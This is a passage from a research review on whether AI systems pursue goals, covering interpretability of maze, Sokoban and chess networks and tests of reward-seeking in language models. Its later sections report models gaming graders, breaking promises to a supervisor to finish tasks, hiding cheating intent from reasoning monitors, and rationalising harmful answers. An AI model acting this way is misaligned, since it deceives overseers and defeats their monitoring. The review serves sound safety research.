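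A low score may mean only that the tester measured the wrong variables. The score also depends on where the agent spends its time, so two almost identical policies can score very differently if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing policies under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from those that only happened to fit the agent's behaviour.

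*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* criticises this measure and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The score does depend on which variables and utility functions the tester chooses. But once the tester has stated those choices, whether they help predict the agent is a matter of fact, as Dennett argued about the intentional stance.

### A classifier for goal-directed policies

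Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid searching for a particular goal. They compare ways of generating policies at random. One way is to pick any policy at all. Another is to pick a random reward function and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. In a third, most situations earn almost no reward, so that a good policy has to look further ahead. The goal-directedness of a policy π is a ratio such as

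G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

If both ways of generating policies are equally common, a classifier can estimate G. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from a random reward function, the estimate of G is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments with 10 states and 4 actions each, then found optimal policies for half of them and used random policies for the rest. The best single predictor of whether a policy was optimal was how rarely it chose to stay in the same state. Policies that kept more states within reach also got higher ratings, which Xu and Rivera see as a link to power-seeking. The results also show how much the measure depends on the rewards it samples, since an agent whose only goal was to stay put could look undirected.

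They then trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. The loss counted every token in some versions, and only one or ten randomly chosen tokens per text in others. A classifier could tell these versions apart from their activations, even when it had been trained on a different set of problems. This suggests that activations can carry traces of how a model was trained, unlike the raw weights in the earlier experiment with linear networks. But a model that gets feedback on fewer tokens need not look further ahead, so the result provides little evidence about goals.

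### What watching an agent leaves open

Even someone who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) asks which choices an observer can rule out there. It assumes that the agent always chooses what it believes to be best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions in the training environment are correct.

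In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B. In training, A cures 60 per cent of patients and B cures 40 per cent, so the system prefers A. The system must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40 per cent of the training patients had. Among the training patients at that level, A cured all and B cured half.

The training data contain nothing about how the other 60 per cent would respond at the new blood pressure. A might cure none of them or all of them, so its overall success rate could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent, and B's from 20 to 80 per cent. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit the training data equally well. In one, A would cure 80 per cent and B 20 per cent. In the other, A would cure 40 per cent and B 80 per cent. The observer doesn't know which model the system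 has learned, so cannot say which treatment it will choose.

The observer can rule out a treatment only if its best possible result is worse than another treatment's worst possible result. This is easier when the new condition was common in training. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients already had the new blood pressure, and that 70 per cent of all patients given A both had it and were cured, compared with 30 per cent of those given B. Depending on how the other 10 per cent would respond, the success rate would be between 70 and 80 per cent for A and between 30 and 40 per cent for B, so the system would certainly choose A. Seeing the system act competently in several environments also narrows the ranges. But if the system knows that something about the environment has changed, and the observer has no information about how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

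Uncertainty about the goal makes prediction even harder. In the original example, A's advantage over B could be as low as −0.4, on a scale where 1 would mean that A cures everyone and B no one. If the system has its own notion of health, which is satisfied in at least 90 per cent of the cases where patients recover, the guaranteed lower limit falls to −0.64. If there is no known connection between that notion and recovery, the limit falls to −1, and the training data don't help.

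These limits apply to an observer who has only records of past behaviour. A tester who can simulate patients taking the second drug can watch what the system prescribes. For situations that nobody can simulate, Bellot and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to our not knowing the system's internal model, so a tester who could read that model might still predict the choice.

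## Looking inside for a goal and a search

Looking inside a system may also help to resolve Okasha's doubt about whether goal-directed processes have anything in common. He argues that they form a real kind only if they share an inner mechanism, and that otherwise observers project goals onto the world. Psychological studies suggest that humans tend from a young age to see purposes where there are none, and scientists may share this bias. Okasha's best candidate for the shared mechanism is an inner representation of the goal, which would have to help cause the behaviour.

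For example, a system might compare the goal it represents with its actual state, then act to reduce the difference. The representation need not be conscious.

Behaviour alone may not reveal whether a system contains a goal and a search. The *Portia* spider's detours look planned, but they follow a simple visual rule. This rule leads the spider along the most direct route to its prey, so a spider that really planned might take exactly the same path.

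### Four findings

A tester needs four findings to show that a network pursues a goal by searching for ways to reach it. Each one rules out an explanation that the earlier ones leave open.

1. **A probe can decode the goal from the network's activations.** It should do better than a probe that sees only the network's input, and better than one trained on a network with random weights. This rules out the possibility that the network has no record of the goal, or that the probe is working out the answer by itself.
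2. **Altering the decoded goal sends the agent to the new goal by a sensible route.** This rules out information that is present but unused. The route matters because an edit that only made the agent turn left, even into a wall, would have changed a movement and not a goal.
3. **The network represents alternatives and compares them.** This rules out a learned rule that goes straight from the goal's location to a single course of action.
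4. **Disrupting the comparison makes the agent choose worse.** This rules out a comparison that occurs in the network but has no influence on what the agent does.

An inner goal in Okasha's sense requires only decoding and redirection. The comparison matters for whether the network is an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define it, because their definition requires a search.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

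An early experiment on redirection used a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) identified 11 channels, grids of activations laid out like the maze, that seemed to track where the cheese was. Without moving the cheese, they set an activation to a positive value near some other square, then measured the probability that the network would take the path to that square.

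This score, averaged over all the open squares of 13-by-13 mazes, was 0.647 when they edited a single channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting the real cheese on the square worked even better. They concluded that the network had other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found.

This kind of edit marks a place without specifying which way to turn at each junction. If the agent then follows the path to that place, the rest of the network must be turning the location into a series of moves. This is good evidence for an inner state that works like a goal, but not for search, because a rule for approaching whatever the channel marks could have the same effect.

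### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a type of recurrent network that plays the game well. The network carries activations from one move to the next and processes each screen three times before it acts. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game or a search algorithm.

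Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict two things about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could be "never". Each probe was given only the 32 activations at that square in one layer, so it had little chance of solving the puzzle by itself. These probes did far better than probes given the board instead of the activations. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved as it waited.

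The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers edited its activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to mark the direction of the first step along the long route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using probes with random weights.

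| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits specified only the start of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest. The activations therefore contain a plan that guides behaviour, which the spider's rule would not provide. But the experiment changed only how the agent reached its goal, which was still to get the boxes onto targets.

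An attempt to change the goal itself was much less successful. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) changed the agent's actions as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases using a probe for the directions of boxes, but in only 4.6 per cent using a probe for the next target. The second probe was also much less accurate, so the network may represent its next target in a way that the probe missed. After the researchers stopped imposing a worse plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it, which is a form of persistence. They found no sign that the network held several plans at once and compared their values, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search.

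A later study of the same network found something much closer to a search. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, discovered that they could read the plan directly from 59 of the network's 96 channels, most of which stand for movement in a particular direction. They then examined the connections between these channels and worked out how a plan forms:

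- Activity starts beside the boxes and the targets.
- Learned connections extend it square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two ends meet.
- Walls produce negative activity. This spreads back along a route that has run into a wall and erases it, so that another route can form.
- Where two routes leave a square in different directions, their channels inhibit each other until only the stronger one remains.

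An invented example shows how this inhibition turns a small advantage into a decision. Suppose the channel for "down" starts at 1.1 and the channel for "right" at 1.0, and at each step a channel's new value is 1.5 times its own value minus half the other's. The values become 1.15 and 0.95, then 1.25 and 0.85, then 1.45 and 0.65, so the gap doubles at each step. Without the subtraction, both values would grow by the same factor and neither would suppress the other.

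The researchers tested several parts of this description. When they erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. The description also helped them fix the network's failure on certain zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15, which it could not solve because activity faded as routes grew longer. After they strengthened the connections by a factor of 1.2, the network could solve these levels up to 25 by 25.

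To disrupt the evaluation of routes, they made the negative activity at obstacles positive. This stopped the neighbouring part of a route from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases for channels that hold longer-term plans, and in 48.9 per cent for short-term channels. In one level, the altered network planned a route straight through a wall. There is less evidence about competition between good routes. On a level built to have two equally good routes, removing the inhibiting connections left both active. This shows what the connections do, but one constructed level can't show how much worse the agent's choices would be in general without them.

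Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a learned optimizer that acts in an environment, and therefore that such systems exist. The case for search is strong, since the network extends partial routes, drops bad ones and chooses between those that remain. It is harder to say what objective the network represents. Training penalized each move by 0.1 points, but the strength of a route's activity does not reflect its length. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect to a target sooner.

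To test this, the researchers gave the network two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both needed two more squares to reach the target, but chose the shorter one when the longer needed three and the shorter still needed two. The researchers treat the strength of activity as a rough learned measure of value that differs harmlessly from the training reward. This description is reasonable, but the measure is spread across many connections rather than contained in a separate scoring rule that a tester could easily replace.

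### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a network with a search algorithm written by programmers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the algorithm. The network assigns a probability to every legal move in a single forward pass. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network does not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on the third move of the sequence.

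For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly so that the network preferred a different move. They then copied activations from the altered board into a pass on the original board, one square at a time. The measure was the fall in the log odds of the correct first move,

log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is its probability. In one layer, copying the activations at the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Leaving aside the altered square and the square where the first move lands, even the most important of the other squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. A probe could also identify where the third move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

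These results show that the network's choice of a move depends on information about a later one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, a process they say one might call search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied this question using 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. When he disrupted the activations at the square of the third move in one line, the first move of the other line often became more likely. He also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, although a probe for the seventh move had low accuracy.

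Both lines clearly affect the choice, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem that the network compares them. The network's last step converts each move's score into a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 1. If two moves have equal scores and someone lowers one score by 1, the probability of the other rises from 50 to 73 per cent, even if the network calculated the scores separately. An image classifier also ends by picking the highest of several scores. Leela's scores are unusual because they depend on what could happen later in the game. Cruz accepts that the results cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. He found, for instance, that one component matters most when a line ends in checkmate and another when it does not.

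Even when the network looks ahead successfully, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to the activations of earlier layers to see which move each layer favoured. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which some earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of them, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

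The network's look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Interfering with information about the third move still lowered the probability of the correct first move, and probes identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles it solved. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the mistakes to a learned preference for safe play that is sensible in ordinary games. When they edited a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit made the network solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

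The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. So the network can contain both look-ahead and a good estimate of success, and still choose a move with a lower estimate. The CoinRun agents showed a similar split between the part that chose moves and the part that predicted reward. Anyone who assumed that the look-ahead determined the output would have wrongly predicted the network's move in all of these puzzles.

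### Optimization with nothing to bring about

Some networks optimize something internally without trying to reach any outcome in the world. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that follow a rule y = wx, with w unknown, and then has to predict y for a new x. It could estimate w by gradient descent on the squared error,

½ Σ(wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives

w = η Σxᵢyᵢ.

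If the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η is 0.2, then w is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, and the network correctly predicts 6 for a new x of 3. With the first pair alone, w would be only 0.4, because one step of a fixed size can't suit every set of examples.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can do this in a single forward pass. Its attention layers add up information from earlier inputs, weighting each input by how well it matches the current one. In a simplified, linear version, the weight for each pair can be η times xᵢ times the new x, and the information added up can be yᵢ. The total is exactly the prediction above. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) describes proofs that, on such regression tasks, the best weights for a one-layer linear transformer carry out one step of gradient descent, adjusted by a fixed matrix. One of these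 proofs also shows that training arrives at such weights.

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) propose the broader hypothesis that training a transformer to predict the next token leads it to build a temporary model of the sequence and improve that model by gradient descent as more tokens arrive. They prove that this is possible in linear transformers by constructing weights that implement it.

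A single step from a fixed starting point is barely a search, since the network never evaluates a second option. Repeated steps come closer, but even a long series would only improve the fit between a formula and numbers already in the input. If the prediction is wrong, the network does not act to make it true. This kind of optimizer has an objective but no goal that a perturbation test could reveal, because it has no outcome to return to. The maze network, by contrast, may have an inner goal but no search.

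### Whether goals can be measured objectively

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Rajcic and Søgaard, argues that neither tests of a network's insides nor behavioural scores can measure goal-directedness objectively. Bush and colleagues did decide in advance to look for the directions of boxes and of the agent, and they might have missed a plan in some other form. But that choice did not settle the result, just as choosing a behavioural test does not settle the score. Any other researcher could repeat their edits and check whether the agent took the long route. To that extent, the experiments answer the objection.

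Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that different systems can implement the same goal differently, and that one system may implement it in several ways at once. This is a serious problem for a single probe meant to detect a goal in any network, like the classifier that failed to identify training tasks from raw weights. It is less serious for interventions, because a tester can find how each network encodes its goal, edit that encoding, and check whether the agent goes where the edit points. Taufeeque and colleagues also found similar path channels and connections in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, though all had the same design and played the same game.

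A network may also implement a goal in several ways at once, which is harder to deal with. In the maze network, editing the known channels redirected the agent less well than moving the cheese, so part of the implementation had not been found. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a goal is absent. If an edit partly works, the agent may have a second record of the goal that still points to the old location.

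Another objection is that calculating what a goal-directed agent would do quickly becomes unmanageable when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. Interventions avoid much of this difficulty because they do not require calculating the best strategy for a whole game. The chess experiments involved an opponent, but the researchers needed only the best line in each puzzle.

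Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task instead of representing a particular goal. Someone looking only for a representation of the goal could find none in an animal that pursues one. This evidence counts against Okasha's proposed mechanism more than against interventions, since a tester could alter the record of progress and see whether behaviour changed to match. The networks discussed here also differ in what they represent. The maze network marks a destination, the Sokoban network builds routes, and Leela stores information about later moves. In all three, an internal state about something not yet reached guides what the network does now. It is too early to say whether they have enough in common to make goal-directedness a real kind.

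It can also be unclear how specific a goal is. A mouse that heads for cheese may want any cheese, this particular piece, or just something to eat. A tester can tell these apart by offering cream cheese, a second piece of the same cheese, or bread. No finite set of tests will separate every possible description of the goal, but descriptions that never predict different behaviour are equally useful for predicting what the mouse will do.

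Interventions are least able to answer the objection that goals depend partly on the environment. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Editing its inner state would send it to a new place whether that state stood for cheese or for yellow things. To find out what normally produces the state, a tester has to change the surroundings, perhaps by putting a bar of yellow soap in the maze. If the mouse goes to the soap, it could have been seeking yellow things all along, or it could have been seeking cheese and made a mistake. The mouse will go to yellow soap again under either description, and the choice between them may depend on its history and usual habitat, as with the frog that snaps at small dark things.

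## Whether language models pursue reward or are only shaped by it

A tester can move the cheese in a maze and see where the agent goes, but an equivalent test for a language model is harder to find. In the reinforcement learning that usually follows pretraining, a *grader*, which may be a set of automatic checks or another language model, scores each answer. Butlin's conclusion that pretrained models have no goals does not cover this training, which rewards whole answers for their results.

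Suppose a model learns to write programs while a grader runs tests on each one. By the end of training, its programs usually pass. At least three hypotheses would explain this:

- The model pursues a high grade, and writes working programs because it expects the grader to reward them.
- It pursues something that usually went with a high grade, such as a working program or a satisfied user.
- It has a large collection of habits that training rewarded, such as checking for empty inputs, and pursues nothing beyond them.

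Whether a model pursues reward matters if it gets the chance to edit the tests that grade its program. A model that pursues high grades has a reason to edit them, while one that aims for a working program does not. A model that runs on habits would edit them only if something similar had been rewarded in training. A real model may be a mixture of these.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a target

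In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued against assuming that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward. He defined a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the computations involved. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reward, but training has never strengthened any tendency to act in order to get the button pressed.

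Turner also argued that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people make that their main aim. Selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it in training, as redness accompanied the doors in the maze. The argument shows that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but not that it is unlikely.

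One of Turner's arguments fits language models badly because he assumed that an agent would learn to value other things before it knew what reward was. A language model has already read about graders and reward when its reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore write "the tests probably check for this" in its first answers, and if those answers score well, training strengthens that way of thinking. Turner accepted this point in 2025 and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did before, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to make it a model's main goal.

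More recent arguments compare the motives that training could select. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) asks what actions a given pattern of thought would choose, and how far those actions would help the pattern to keep its influence once the developers release the model. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of pattern that could do well:

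- *Fitness-seekers* want that influence for its own sake, or want something close to its cause, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want it as a means to some other long-term goal.
- *Kludges* pursue a set of substitutes that happened to score well, such as flattering the user or writing the expected test results into a program.

The best-adapted patterns of each kind would produce the same actions in training, so selection on behaviour cannot favour one over another. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several things a fitness-seeker might want. Which motive emerges must depend on something other than this selection, such as what the model learned in pretraining or which patterns are simplest for the network to learn. Only experiments can show which of these patterns a given model resembles.

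### A maze with a useless key

Pursuit of a goal is easier to test when the user states the goal in the prompt, because the tester knows what it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, in text mazes. On each turn the model received the whole maze, reasoned in writing, and moved one square towards a goal. The test used five maze sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, with 10 random mazes for each combination and 10 attempts at each maze.

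The share of the model's moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3 per cent in the smallest mazes to 78.7 per cent in the largest. It was 100 per cent in mazes with no inner walls and 66.6 per cent in the densest. The researchers then reflected each maze, rotated it by a quarter turn, transposed it, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes keep the length of the shortest route the same, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance.

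This is some evidence that the model was following the goal rather than a fixed rule about direction, such as the CoinRun agents' habit of running right. But if the researchers placed the starts and goals at random, such a habit would help in about as many mazes as it hurt, so reflecting every maze would leave the average unchanged even for a model that strongly preferred to go right. Comparing results for goals on the left and goals on the right would be a more sensitive test.

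The researchers also built mazes with a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still collected it in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed through a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same maze without a key.

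The figure of 75 per cent is less striking than it sounds, because it describes only the non-optimal moves, which made up about 3 per cent of moves in the maze with no door. If half of them would have gone towards the key by chance, Lee and McShea's formula gives a persistence of 0.5. The chance rate may be higher, because a move off the shortest route may naturally lead towards whatever lies away from that route.

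The researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress this association in favour of its task. The behaviour would then be left over from training. It resembles the way Langosco and colleagues' agents collected spare keys, but those agents had earned rewards by using keys, and nobody has shown that GPT-OSS-20B ever did. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained what keys and doors do.

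A tester could separate these explanations with a few changes to the prompt:

1. State that keys open nothing and that each one costs points. If the model stops collecting them, it had probably taken them to be useful for its task.
2. Use the letter K for a stone and another letter for the key. If the model goes to the stone, it has a habit tied to the letter.
3. If it still goes to the key, block its way there. A goal should lead it to find another route, while a weak association should not.

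For now, a leftover association seems more likely than a goal. In every run, the model had enough steps to fetch the key and still reach the exit, yet it usually left the key alone. Such leftovers are not surprising, since Brown and Young's maze agents also kept preferences from a first stage of training after a second stage stopped rewarding those preferences.

The researchers also looked for a map of the maze in the model's activations. A probe that received the activations and a square's coordinates correctly identified the square's contents about 70 per cent of the time, and up to 75.7 per cent for one maze size. A simpler, linear probe reached only 39.1 per cent on mazes of that size. The goal location predicted by the first probe was, on average, less than two steps from the correct square. That probe's accuracy dropped from 75 to 60 per cent after the model had reasoned in writing.

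The decoded map might explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right if the decoded map were correct. Some of these matches must be chance, because an inaccurate map will often make a wrong move look right. Over all moves, the real maze predicted the model's choices better than the decoded map did (about 87 per cent compared with 83 per cent).

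Altering the activations gave weaker results. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the maze or at the token just before the move. Replacing them at the maze tokens is close to showing the model a different maze, while replacing them at the last token is close to copying a finished decision. The study therefore decoded a goal's location from the activations but didn't show that the model uses this information to choose its moves.

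### Ability and effort

A model may fail in a large maze because it cannot find the way or because it doesn't use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tries to separate the two. It compares a model's score with what the model could have achieved by fully using its abilities:

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R_c] − E[R₀]).

R is the model's actual score, R₀ is the score of a model that acts at random, and R_c is the score the model would get if it fully used its ability. E again stands for an average. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that contain random errors. To estimate R_c, the researchers separately ask the model for the height of a single block, record its errors, and simulate the towers it would build if it were always that accurate.

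Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 centimetres tall on average, and a model that could build one of 17 centimetres builds one of 16. It scores 1/2. A model that measures badly and could reach only 16 centimetres would score 1 for the same tower, because it did as well as it could.

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1 on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when its only task was to estimate height. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

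These models are all old now, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful, but it measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. The researchers point out that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early might do so out of a habit of brevity or because it is pursuing a high grade from a grader that preferred brief answers, and either would lower its score in the same way.

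### Planning ahead in text

A model could more easily pursue a grade for a whole answer if it could prepare for what it will write later. Lindsey and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did this when writing a rhyming couplet. Before the model began the second line, its activations represented words that could end it, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with another rhyme. When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

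Changing the planned word changed the words before it, which is stronger evidence of planning than decoding alone. But it is not evidence that the model pursues reward. Poets choose their rhymes in advance, so doing the same can help a network predict poetry.

The grid-world researchers also tried to decode the next 10 moves together from the model's activations. Their best decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the model reasoned, and 66.5 per cent using those from after. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative. Using them, the decoder got all of the next five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. That baseline is easy to beat, because routes through a maze often continue in the same direction for several squares. The results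 suggest that the model has a rough plan covering a few moves.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Psychologists found out whether rats pressed a lever for food by making the food unpleasant while the lever was absent. The equivalent for a language model is to change its beliefs about the grader while it isn't doing a task. Suppose a model usually writes its programs in a certain style. The hypotheses then predict different results:

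| Hypothesis | Model learns that only the grader now prefers another style | Model learns that only users now prefer another style |
|---|---|---|
| It pursues a high grade | It changes style | It keeps its style |
| It pursues users' satisfaction | It keeps its style | It changes style |
| It runs on habits | It keeps its style | It keeps its style |

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research carried out such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They generated thousands of false memos, articles and transcripts describing what the grader rewards, and trained the model to predict their text. They chose this over stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or realise that it was being tested. The documents never described how a model responds, so the model could not just copy the behaviour.

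An early version, which changed beliefs about one party at a time, did not work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. The final version therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature f, such as double quotation marks, and that users prefer the alternative. Another copy learns the reverse. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two copies use f, the measure is

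log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₂/(1 − p₂)).

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party for two of them, but for the model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this partly to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. That explanation is plausible, but it means that a single positive result is weak evidence, and changes over the course of training are more informative.

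The researchers compared four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, the leadership and European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

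Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. When a late checkpoint had learned from documents that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, about as often as before it saw any documents. When it had learned instead that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks, it broke the promise 9 per cent of the time. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent. On the scale above, the difference between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one.

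A habit of finishing tasks cannot explain these results, because the late checkpoint gave up the task when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. This is close to the choice in Turner's definition, between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. Unlike the test on a frozen network, this one changes the weights, so the documents might have altered habits directly. That is less likely because similar documents about users and European law did not have a growing effect.

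Even so, the model may not want high grades for their own sake. It would behave the same way if it wanted them only to protect some other goal from further training, and Højmark and colleagues count both cases as reward-seeking. Or the model may have a very general habit of finding out how an answer will be scored and then giving what scores well. If this habit works in new situations and adapts to new information about the grader, it differs little in practice from a goal.

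Training a model to cheat on tests also made it more sensitive to the grader. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained this way shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the original.

### What a model writes about its reasons

Many language models reason in writing before they answer, and some write about their graders. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. Metagaming became more common during o3's reinforcement learning, even in tasks where the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also began to search its surroundings for a grader.

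Reasoning about reward is evidence that a model represents its grader, but it may not explain what the model does. In a test where the model could give false answers to a safety board, this reasoning increased during training while the rate of misaligned actions did not change overall. Schoen and Nitishinskaya accept that the text does not directly show the reasons for these actions. The post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* expresses doubt that their published transcripts show metagaming at all.

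A model can also act on a reason without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues ran two o3 checkpoints through tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. The checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took final actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, the model aimed its action at the grader without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

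Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and what it is trying to do. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that a monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it read a model's written reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. But when they trained a model against such a monitor, the model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. Someone relying on the written reasoning could then have concluded that the model no longer intended to cheat. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

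Even reasoning that nobody has penalised may be a poor guide to motive. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained versions of GPT-OSS-20B to follow a short list of rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded these versions and the original model for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests were written as mathematics problems. By the end, all of them gave harmful answers at about the same rate. In the versions that had learned the rules, 92 per cent of harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made knife was only a small weapon. The figure for the original model was 34 per cent, and its reasoning often included no justification.

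The same rewards produced similar behaviour with different stated reasons. The simplest explanation is that the excuses came from training on the rules, while the harmful answers came from the later rewards. If so, a tester who believed the excuses might try to correct the model's interpretation of its rules. But Khursheed and colleagues found that reminding the models of their rules fell far short of restoring their earlier refusals.

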